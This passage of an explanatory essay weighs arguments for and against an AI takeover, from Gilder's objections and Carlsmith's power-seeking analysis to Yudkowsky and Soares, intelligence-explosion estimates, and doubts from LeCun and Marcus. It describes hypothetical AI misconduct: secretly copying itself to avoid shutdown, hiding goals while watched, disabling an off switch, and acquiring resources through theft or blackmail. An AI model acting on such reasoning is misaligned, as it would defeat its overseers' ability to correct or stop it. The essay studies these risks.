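Turing introduced oracles in his doctoral thesis two years later, for a different purpose. He had already proved that no Turing machine can solve certain problems. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Turing then imagined a machine that could consult an oracle, which would supply the answers to one such problem. He wanted to know which problems would remain unsolvable even with that help.

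Turing said that the oracle could not be a machine, which may be what attracted Gilder to the idea. But programmers aren't oracles either, because they have no general method for solving the halting problem, and nothing in Turing's thesis suggests that they do.

Without the word "oracle", Gilder's claim is that people have to set computers going. That is true, though people now write less of the resulting program than they used to. But starting a computer doesn't guarantee that people will stay in control of it, just as having a child doesn't guarantee that the child will still obey forty years later.

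### Maps, games and the real world

Gilder's argument about games is better. In *Gaming AI* he accepts that computers beat people at chess and Go, but thinks we can learn little from this about the rest of life. He says that in a game, the map is the territory. A computer's record of a Go board leaves out nothing that matters to the game, while a map of California leaves out nearly everything about California.

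Gilder borrows the rest of his argument from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Haven’t Created True Thinking Machines* explains it with a carton of eggs. The example has three parts: the eggs, the symbol "12", and a person for whom the symbol means something about the eggs. Gilder thinks AI has the symbols but no interpreter, so it cannot detect when the symbols do not match the world. It also learns only from records of the past, which he compares to looking in a rear-view mirror.

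This weakness is real, and the system that kept going to the coin's old location had it. Gilder's review of a book by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey mentions another difficulty, Moravec's paradox, which is that robots struggle with things people find easy, such as hiking, while computers do well at things people find hard, such as chess. An AI system would have to overcome this difficulty to run the world without people.

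But an agent can check its map against the territory. It can run a program, see that it fails and try something else, without a person interpreting the error message. And in some important areas, the map is the territory. A bank balance is an entry in a database, and it doesn't describe a separate pile of coins. The same is true of passwords and most financial contracts. An AI system could do a lot of damage entirely within the kind of world where Gilder admits that computers excel.

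### One brain and the internet

Gilder often says that a single human brain is about as densely connected as the entire internet. He says in Mind Matters' *Has the Singularity Been Called Off?* that a map of either one takes about a zettabyte (10²¹ bytes). The brain runs on 12 to 14 watts, while the internet needs billions.

The comparison is shaky. Researchers at Google and Harvard collected 1.4 petabytes of microscope images from one cubic millimetre of human brain. A whole brain is about a million times bigger, so images of all of it would fill roughly a zettabyte, but a plain list of its perhaps 100 trillion connections might take up a millionth of that space. The Independent Institute's mostly sympathetic review of *Gaming AI* reports that the book's zettabyte figure for the internet is the total amount of data online in 2017, which isn't a measure of the internet's connections.

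The brain is remarkably energy-efficient, but that doesn't protect us. Gilder told Robinson that the computer that played Garry Kasparov at chess used "essentially gigawatts" and was connected to cloud data centres. But that computer, IBM's Deep Blue, was a single machine, and the match took place in 1997, before the cloud existed. Deep Blue won even though Kasparov used far less energy.

Power consumption does matter to control in another way, because people can cut off a data centre's electricity. Gilder could use this point, but the ability to cut the power would only make a takeover harder, not impossible.

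### Does a takeover require consciousness?

Gilder's arguments rest on his belief that consciousness produces thought, and that people are conscious because they are "created in the image of their Creator". Most people who expect thinking machines assume instead that thought comes first and that consciousness may emerge from it. The Independent Institute's reviewer sees this as the central issue. If human minds are the product of material forces, AGI is possible, even if nobody can build it yet, but otherwise it may be impossible.

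Philosophers have argued about this for centuries, and they won't settle it soon. But the question of a takeover doesn't have to wait for them. Gilder's argument seems to be:

1. Machines cannot be conscious.
2. Nothing can think without being conscious.
3. Nothing can take power from people without thinking.

Even if we grant him the first two, the third becomes doubtful if "thinking" means something only conscious beings do, because a system might do everything a takeover requires without thinking in this sense. The American philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols, without understanding a word. Searle concluded that computers don't understand anything. But the man's answers are still good, and if they were instructions for breaking into a bank, they would work even though he didn't understand them.

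Many harmful things have no mind. The virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic, for example, killed tens of millions of people. Some people at Asilomar were thinking of this kind of danger. Anca Dragan, then a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that robots would not try to revolt against humanity but would try to optimise whatever people told them to, so people had to be careful what they asked for.

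Gilder could reply that a virus cannot invent a new plan when people start to fight back. Taking over the world would presumably require outwitting people repeatedly in situations nobody had seen before, and perhaps only a conscious mind is creative enough for that. This argument is much better than the one from Gödel because it rests on a claim about what machines can do, which can be tested.

### The ARC puzzles

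In *Freedom and the Future*, where he reviews Frey's book, Gilder (2026) himself cites a test of this kind, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The software engineer François Chollet published it in 2019 to measure how well a system picks up a new skill. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be that every blue shape falls until it hits something. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

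Gilder, using figures from Frey, reports that language models grew ten thousandfold between 2019 and 2024 while their scores on ARC-AGI stayed close to zero, with GPT-4 at around 5 percent. This is fair for most of the period, but in December 2024 Chollet announced in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that a new OpenAI model had scored 75.7 percent. Gilder's review, published in the summer of 2026, mentions no later results.

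There are now three versions of the test:

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 5% (GPT-4) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Single digits | 77.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Google published the ARC-AGI-2 figure for its own Gemini 3.1 Pro when it released the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, published the later figures for the other two versions in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). ARC-AGI-2 has harder grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 replaces them with small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them.

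The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of scaffolding. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard version, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9 percent with a version that uses features OpenAI designed to help the model manage what it has seen so far. The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with other models, such as Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16 percent in July. The higher score is also informative, because anyone who puts an agent to work will choose the scaffolding that helps it most.

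These results undermine Gilder's argument from ARC. If low scores were evidence that machines lack the creativity to acquire new skills, high scores are evidence that they have at least some. Scores also rose faster with each version. Models took about five years to pass 75 percent on the first version and less than one year on the second. On the third, they rose from almost zero to 62.7 percent in under six months.

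They don't show that Astra is conscious, or that it could take over anything. ARC puzzles are small, self-contained worlds, so Gilder could fairly say that the map is still the territory. Developers can also train their models on similar puzzles, which makes a high score less impressive. The ARC Prize Foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. Each time models caught up, Chollet and his colleagues designed a new test that people found easy and machines at first could hardly do. If they can keep doing this, Gilder is right that machines lack something, but it doesn't follow that machines will always lack it.

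### AI as a tool

Gilder called AI "a terrific extension of human intelligence" and compared it to the abacus and the calculator, which also beat people at certain tasks. He expects it to take over rote work and leave people free for things that suit them better. In November 2025 he said that AI would make people more productive and therefore more employable, according to Mind Matters' *George Gilder* (2025). He also said that it would produce "all sorts of surprising outcomes", which seems inconsistent with his view of machines unless he meant that the surprises would come from the people using it.

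This is a good description of how most people use AI today. Someone who asks a chatbot to translate a letter is using it as a tool, and may well get more done. Economists disagree about how many jobs AI will create or destroy, but Gilder could be right about jobs even if he is wrong about Gödel.

Gilder's description of AI as a tool fits agents less well. He agreed with Robinson's suggestion that AI still has to be held in a human hand, but companies sell agents because they can work for hours without anyone directing them. Gilder's arguments about minds also don't address passive loss of control, which can happen even if the tool does exactly what people want.

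Gilder does worry about who owns the tools. He told Robinson that he was arguing against a future in which eight giant companies and China govern everyone's minds from the cloud, and he expected blockchains, shared records that no single company controls, to prevent it. His record as a forecaster is mixed. Gerard, who disagrees with him about almost everything, credits him with describing something very like the smartphone in the early 1990s. But in 2018 Gilder predicted that Google's data centres would end up like abandoned aluminium plants, and Google has kept building more since then.

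## How could AI take control, according to researchers who fear it?

Researchers who fear an AI takeover argue about what training produces, what a capable planner has reason to do, and whether people could stop it. They mostly leave consciousness aside. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives one of the most detailed versions of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people.

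Carlsmith's argument starts from the way developers make AI, rather than from the chimpanzee comparison that Musk uses. He calls that comparison suggestive but "far from airtight", pointing out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

### How an AI system could acquire the wrong goal

Training rewards behaviour and doesn't specify a goal, so systems with quite different goals can perform equally well in training, as the coin experiment showed. A developer who sees a system behave well in tests therefore learns how it acts in those situations, but much less about what goals it would pursue in others.

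Researchers usually compare AI training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it didn't make people want as many descendants as possible. It made them like sex and sugar, which helped them survive and reproduce. Contraception and sweets now let people satisfy those desires without leaving more descendants. Carlsmith finds the comparison sobering but doesn't think it is strong evidence, because unlike evolution, AI developers can try to prevent this kind of result.

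An AI system might also have no real goals. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) looks for weaknesses in the case for AI risk, but first lists the main reasons people expect AI systems to have goals. Goal-directed systems are likely to be valuable, so companies will want them, and training may produce them even when nobody intends it.

Nate Soares goes further in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He thinks that any system able to design something complicated that works in the real world must focus on the consequences of its choices, which he counts as planning. Carlsmith replies in the same document that squirrels hide nuts for the winter without planning for winter in general. An AI system might similarly do one difficult job very well without applying its planning to anything else. If most useful AI plans only in this narrow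 way, much of the argument that AI could take control fails.

A system that plans more broadly could also hide its goals. If it understands that developers will retrain it when it misbehaves, it has a reason to behave well while they are watching, whatever its goals are. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but doesn't assume it will be common. The system would have to care about what happens after its release, expect to gain from being released, and avoid detection by people looking for this behaviour.

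### Why very different goals could lead to the same behaviour

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI with the wrong goal might be dangerous even if the goal seems harmless, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve after being switched off. Nick Bostrom later named this idea instrumental convergence. He added that an agent would usually have reason to prevent changes to its goals, since a future version with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones.

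Suppose an agent's goal is to prove as many theorems as it can in a year. It would prove 1,000 if it ran all year, but there is a 50 percent chance that its operators will switch it off halfway through, after it has proved 500. If it did nothing to prevent the shutdown, it would prove an average of 750.

The agent could instead try to copy itself secretly to a computer that its operators don't control. If they catch it, they shut it down before it proves any theorems; otherwise it proves all 1,000. If the chance of getting caught is *q*, the agent proves an average of 1,000 × (1 − *q*) theorems, which is more than 750 whenever *q* is below 25 percent. If escaping also let the agent take over a second data centre and double its output, the average would exceed 750 whenever *q* is below 62.5 percent.

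The percentages would be the same if the agent's goal were to collect stamps or cure patients rather than prove theorems, even though it had no desire to survive for its own sake and no hostility to its operators. That is why people who fear a takeover aren't reassured by a system's innocent purpose.

Better monitoring would weaken the incentive by raising *q*. An agent that cares only about today's theorems gains nothing from avoiding a shutdown in six months, and one that strongly dislikes breaking rules may refuse to escape whatever its chance of success. The example also assumes that the agent adds up the theorems it expects from each option and chooses the option with the higher total, which a trained system may not do.

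Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that in certain simplified decision problems, an ideal agent would keep its options open under most possible goals. Being switched off would remove nearly all of those options. Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that many such theorems face five challenges. Even a sound theorem about ideal agents would not establish whether training produces such agents.

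### From seeking power to having it

An agent that seeks power may not get any. Carlsmith treats this as a separate step and lists advantages that could help. A developer can copy an AI system in minutes, whereas a human expert takes decades to grow up and train. The copies might share information and coordinate better than any group of people. Computers are also fast. A brain cell fires at most a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor completes about 2 billion cycles in that time. (This doesn't make AI ten million times faster at thinking, because a model needs an enormous number of operations to produce one word.)

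Many of the routes to power that Carlsmith describes are ordinary. AI systems could steal money or earn it by selling useful services, then rent computers to run more copies of themselves. They could get people to do physical work by paying, persuading or blackmailing them. Soares notes that someone with an internet connection can already hire people they never meet for jobs such as making RNA. If factories, weapons and power grids become more automated, AI systems will need less human help to run them.

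An AI would face obstacles at each point. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide. Companies and governments would have their own AI systems to detect intruders. Outperforming the best individual human is also much easier than outperforming a large organisation with good equipment. Carlsmith told Soares that it is harder to describe how a takeover would happen without advanced biotechnology, microscopic machines or almost unlimited hacking ability. Soares thinks those abilities are achievable, and that the main thing missing is enough high-quality thinking.

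People could lose control of the world even if no single AI system ruled it. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human rules the world. Many competing AI systems could together run most of science and industry, leaving people with little say in either.

### Why developers might deploy a system they don't understand

A careful developer could avoid much of this by not releasing a system until they understood it. But if one company spends an extra year on safety, a less careful company may take its customers. Making a system safe can require extra money or reduce what the system can do, which researchers call the "alignment tax". The larger this tax is, the greater the advantage for companies that skip the safety work.

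Carlsmith thinks it plausible that somebody will deploy the best AI agents even after every reasonably cautious developer knows that these agents sometimes seek power. He compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to reach a consensus by the 1980s, but emissions kept rising.

People have sometimes shown more restraint. Carlsmith mentions that several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and that people have largely avoided cloning humans. He expects that some smaller AI disasters would come before a catastrophe, and that people would respond by recalling products, passing laws or signing treaties. But an AI clever enough to see how power would be useful might also see the risk of being caught, and so avoid giving such warnings.

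### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises about events before 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. He called the numbers subjective and unstable, and said readers should not rely on them heavily. The last two columns of the table illustrate how other people might fill it in.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | More worried (illustration) | Less worried (illustration) |
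|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build these systems | 65% | 95% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 70% | 30% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 50% | 10% |
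| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | About 5% | About 17% | About 0.15% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's numbers gives 5.1 percent. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit every premise. In a note added in May 2022, he said his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent but didn't say which premises he had changed.

The "more worried" total is about 115 times the "less worried" one. No single premise differs by more than a factor of six, but the differences multiply. Neither column is absurd, and even someone who gave the "less worried" estimates would accept that developers will probably have strong reasons to build these systems if they can. Two experts who both understand the argument may give estimates a hundred times apart because they disagree somewhat about several steps.

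Most of the gap comes from the third and fifth premises, which concern how hard it is to make the systems safe and whether people could contain a serious failure. On the third, Carlsmith thought that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, but he also expected some developers to misjudge their systems or knowingly take the risk. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion of damage is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, very far from the loss of all human power. But he thought the outlook would be dire if things had already gone that wrong.

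His own answer varied too, from about 1 percent to about 40 percent when he entered the lowest and highest numbers he found reasonable. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood.

### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Soares, who thinks Carlsmith's figure is much too low, objects to the method as well as the numbers. He argues that people avoid probabilities near 100 percent because they like to sound reasonably uncertain. If someone gives each of six premises a 50 percent chance, the combined probability is about 1.6 percent. With three premises, it is 12.5 percent. The result then depends mostly on how many premises someone divides the argument into. Soares suspects that this explains much of Carlsmith's 5 percent.

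He adds that the later probabilities should usually be high. If the first two or three unlikely-sounding steps in a forecast come true, the forecaster probably understood something important, which makes the remaining steps more likely. Someone who still gives each of those steps a 40 percent chance has not updated enough.

Soares also shows that the same trick makes catastrophe look likely when someone splits survival, rather than catastrophe, into steps. Suppose that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and take the danger seriously. Someone who gives these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent would get a 22.5 percent chance of survival. (Soares says these aren't his own figures.)

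Carlsmith accepts that this bias exists and that his premises, taken strictly, give a lower bound. But some events do require several things to go wrong, and treating them as a single event can hide that. For example, multiplying probabilities is the right way to estimate the chance that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thinks a takeover needs at least three things to be true: advanced AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to deal with it. He also doubts that humanity would need all three conditions in Soares's survival argument. People might manage with less than 20 years, for instance.

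Carlsmith had also tried a version with only three premises, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He was already used to the longer version, so this is weaker evidence than Soares's numbers that the number of premises matters little. Soares gave the three premises 85, 95 and 95 percent, or about 77 percent in all, and his quick estimates for the six-premise version came to about 69 percent. The longer version lowered his answer by only eight percentage points, so the number of premises cannot explain most of the gap between 5 percent and 77 percent. Soares and Carlsmith disagree about AI itself, and about how well people would respond to a disaster.

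A low total can also be a more confident claim than it sounds. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* pointed out that estimating a 5 percent chance of catastrophe means being about 95 percent confident that none will happen, which seemed to them like a lot.

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In September 2025, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published the strongest version of the argument as a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises the book's central claim, which is that the leading companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than humans at everything, and that life on Earth will end if they succeed.

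Yudkowsky and Soares use most of the steps above but think each is close to certain. They say developers grow an AI system rather than build it, so it will end up with strange goals that nobody chose. Very few of those goals would be best served by a world with living, free humans. A superintelligence would have other uses for the planet's matter and energy. It would also have a reason to remove people, because they might build a rival superintelligence.

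These researchers also think the AI system would win against humans, although they cannot say how. Someone who plays chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. The comparison is imperfect because chess players start with equal pieces, while an escaped AI system might start with very few resources and face opponents who control the power stations.

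Their most distinctive claim is that people get only one try at preventing a takeover. Developers can test their safety methods on weaker AI systems, which cannot take over, but the methods have to work on the first system that can. They compare this with launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't bring back from space to fix a mistake. These researchers argue that if the methods fail on a superintelligence, nobody will be left to improve them. They therefore want governments everywhere to stop the development of superintelligence.

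Many people who worry about an AI takeover aren't certain it will happen. Yoshua Bengio's endorsement, quoted in *No, Seriously, If Anyone Builds It, [Probably] Everyone Dies*, praises the authors for exploring "these possibilities", which is much milder than the book's title. The philosopher William MacAskill considers the risk of a takeover high but not extremely high, and suggests a range of 1 to 40 percent. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that the authors don't fully explain some of their premises. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds the case incomplete. Transformer's *Book Review* says the book should wake people up but calls it a chore to read.

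Some of the disagreement is about tactics. According to Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, moderates believe a cautious message keeps them on good terms with industry and government. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might act if someone stated the danger plainly.

In replies to Soares written before the book, Carlsmith disagrees with him about the danger itself. He doubts that there will be a single moment when developers turn on an AI system and just hope it is safe. He expects them to release systems in limited settings, see what goes wrong, and withdraw those that cause trouble. Each release would carry some risk, but developers would learn from it.

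Soares thinks ability can jump too suddenly for that. He says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours by six-year-olds. If AI moves from one level to the other in a weekend, developers won't learn much about the later failures from the early ones. Carlsmith grants that this could happen, but points out that technologies often improve gradually. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and years passed before anyone crossed the Atlantic in one.

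They also disagree about whether a warning would make governments act. Soares calls the COVID-19 pandemic a $10 trillion warning, and predicts that governments still won't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. He expects them to waste any warning about AI in the same way. Carlsmith finds the comparison fairly compelling, but thinks a large enough disaster would be different. If an AI system killed 50 million people and everyone knew it, he can imagine countries banning AI research and threatening to bomb one another's data centres. Soares agrees that this might change things, but he doubts it will happen, because the system would have to be capable enough to kill 50 million people but not quite capable enough to kill everyone.

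Carlsmith seems more persuasive about how developers release AI, since they have already released many models and learn from the failures. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that none of those models could have taken over, so experience with them proves little about the first one that can. Both points can be true, in which case whether the book's near certainty is justified depends on how different that system will be from the one before it.

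### Could AI research speed itself up?

The risk depends a lot on how fast AI improves, because people need time to notice failures and correct them. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) explains that the process can repeat, with each AI system building the next.

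Twenty-two researchers examined this possibility in a September 2026 paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less. The researchers include Bengio; Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site.

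Chan and colleagues focus on software because better chips usually take years to design and manufacture, while a company can use a better model for AI research almost immediately. They estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, the computers could do the daily work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say this figure could be about ten times too high or too low, and they assume that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models.

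More researchers won't necessarily mean faster progress, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones are used up. Chan and colleagues use a number called *r* to compare the effect of added research labour with that of rising difficulty. If AI does all the research and *r* is above 1, each improvement adds enough labour to make the next one come sooner. If *r* is below 1, the added labour can't keep up with the rising difficulty, and progress slows.

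Estimates of *r* from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Based on averaged figures from those areas, each doubling of software quality would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the second would take about 3.4 months and the third about 2.6. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, so AI would advance as much in about five weeks as it does in a year now.

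That calculation is much less certain than it looks. In two of the three areas, the plausible range for *r* includes values below 1. The historical data also come from years when companies were rapidly buying more computers, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have come from the added hardware, which would make the estimates of *r* too high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements in post-training and scaffolding, which could make them too low.

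Chan and colleagues name other obstacles. A shortage of computing power could prevent an explosion altogether if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, though the evidence on this is mixed. Some research tasks may be hard to automate. A large training run can take three months or more, no matter how many AI researchers there are. In fields such as biology, AI systems may also have to wait for slow real-world experiments.

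Chan and colleagues conclude that preparing for an explosion is urgent, though they are cautious about whether one will happen. They say that AI hasn't yet raised research productivity enough to trigger one, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They expect AI to do most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it.

An intelligence explosion would make several steps of the takeover argument more likely. People would no longer do the research themselves, so they would have fewer chances to spot a fault and might lose the expertise to fix it. A misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors so that they shared its goals. Developers would have much less time between a first serious failure and a system that nobody could stop. But AI could also speed up safety research, and if it became superhuman in a few fields long before the rest, people would have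 more time to respond.

A takeover could happen without an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith puts less weight on rapid self-improvement than many earlier writers did, and Soares doesn't rely heavily on AI speeding up research before AGI arrives. If *r* were below 1, developers would probably have more time to learn from their mistakes, but a system with the wrong goals would still have the same reasons to avoid being switched off.

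## Why do other researchers doubt that AI will take control?

Many researchers who, unlike Gilder, accept that machines can be intelligent still doubt that AI will take control. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton for work on neural networks, thinks machines will have only the drives their builders give them. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus think that language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, can't become capable enough to take control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become very capable but think people can stop it from gaining much power. These doubts concern different steps of Carlsmith's argument, so one can be wrong even if the others are right.

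### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Steven Pinker says in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal and doesn't supply the goal itself. People combine intelligence with ambition because natural selection produced both. Ancestors who beat their rivals to food and mates left more descendants. AI systems didn't evolve this way, so Pinker thinks people who fear a takeover are wrong to assume that intelligence brings ambition with it.

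LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made much the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. LeCun often mentions orangutans, which are very clever but live mostly alone and care much less about rank than chimpanzees. He concludes that the wish to dominate comes from living in competitive groups. He also points out that the cleverest people are rarely in charge.

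In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun also proposes a machine that predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the one with the lowest "cost". Engineers would fix part of that cost permanently. If they assigned a very high cost to hurting a person, the machine would choose plans that avoid it, much as a navigation app routes around a closed road.

LeCun and Pinker are probably right that intelligence doesn't bring ambition with it, but instrumental convergence doesn't require ambition. In an online debate with LeCun in 2019, Stuart Russell used the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which it can't do when it is off. Suppose the coffee is worth 100 points to the robot, and there is a 2 percent chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. By disabling the switch first, it gains two points on average.

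LeCun replied that engineers would have to be very foolish to build such a robot without safeguards. If they subtracted five points for disabling the switch, the robot would leave it alone. But the robot might instead lock the door so that nobody can reach the switch, and the engineers would need another penalty for that. LeCun expects them to find and close such loopholes, as lawmakers do with companies. Whether they could do so in time depends on how much damage a machine can do through a loophole before anyone notices.

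His argument has a bigger problem when applied to current AI. Today's chatbots have no list of costs that an engineer can edit, and they learn from human writing, which contains plenty of ambition. A model might pick up human drives by imitation even though it didn't evolve them. LeCun himself considers language models hard to control and gives this as one reason for replacing them, so his reassurance applies mainly to the machines he hopes people will build instead.

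Pinker's second argument is that an AI brilliant enough to outwit everyone wouldn't be so stupid that it turned people into paperclips because someone asked for paperclips. He thinks it would know what the person meant. It probably would, but knowing what people want is different from wanting it too. Pinker's own first argument implies this, because if intelligence doesn't supply goals, it doesn't supply good ones either.

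### Why LeCun and Marcus expect language models to fall short

An AI system without the necessary ability can't take over, whatever its goals are. LeCun has argued that language models will always struggle with long tasks because their errors accumulate. A model writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has an independent probability *e* of making the answer irreversibly wrong. An answer of *n* tokens then has a probability of (1 − *e*)ⁿ of being right. If *e* is 0.1 percent, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 percent chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost none.

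The calculation is correct, but its assumptions are doubtful. A person doing a long sum also makes mistakes, then checks the work and fixes them. Current models often write thousands of tokens of intermediate steps, go back when something looks wrong, and reach better answers than they would with a short reply.

LeCun also thinks that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He estimated in 2024 that a large language model learns from about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the child's eyes send the brain about 20 megabytes a second, which adds up to about 10¹⁵ bytes, or 50 times as much. Much of this visual data is repetitive, since a wall looks the same from one second to the next, but LeCun believes that children learn how objects behave from that repetition. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds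 AI with an internal model of the physical world.

LeCun's record on this is mixed. In 2022 he said that no model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots soon answered such questions correctly, though those answers don't show that they could repair a power station. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that LeCun still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

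Marcus's main objection is that neural networks generalise badly to situations unlike their training. In the 1990s he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, which always end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it still put a 0 at the end. A person would have seen that the rule was to copy the input. Marcus thinks that today's much larger networks have the same weakness, but that their vast training data hides it. He wants developers to combine neural networks with explicit rules, and in 2022 he published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*.

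This weakness makes AI less capable, but not clearly safer. Marcus's network made the same kind of mistake as the system that kept going to the coin's old location. If AI systems become capable anyway and keep generalising this way, people will have more reason to worry about the systems' goals.

### What the measurements of 2025 and 2026 show

If language models were near a limit, their progress should have slowed by now. METR, a nonprofit in California that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. Then it fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, called the agent's 50 percent time horizon. A horizon of one hour means that the agent completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour,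 however long the agent itself takes.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates how difficult each test is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that took different tests.

| Model | Date | METR time horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 142.3 |
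| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

The time horizons come from METR's reports and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and the index scores come from Epoch's website. A dash means only that the table gives no figure. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Other groups later estimated that the recent doubling time was about four months.

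METR is running out of hard tasks for its measurements. It considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and in March 2026 it made a correction to its method that lowered recent results by up to 20 percent. We therefore can't use its measurements to tell whether the trend continued through the summer of 2026, but we can partly answer that question with Epoch's index. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, and the best score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The points have no natural meaning, so we can't say how much cleverer a model with 17 more points is, but there is no sign that progress is reaching a limit.

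LeCun and Marcus could reply that recent models aren't just bigger versions of the ones they criticised. Developers have added a lot of reinforcement learning, and they let models run programs, which follow the kind of explicit rules that Marcus recommends. This is a reasonable defence of what they said about language models alone, but it offers little reassurance to people worried about a takeover, because they care about what the whole system can do.

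The measurements leave many questions unanswered, starting with how reliable agents are. Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that agents behave roughly as if they had a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. If so, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would succeed at 96 percent of one-hour tasks, but it would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 14 minutes. It would complete a month-long project of 160 working hours about once in 1,000 attempts. This repeats LeCun's calculation with real data. But if the horizon doubled every four months, in a little over a year an agent would have a 50 percent chance of completing the same project.

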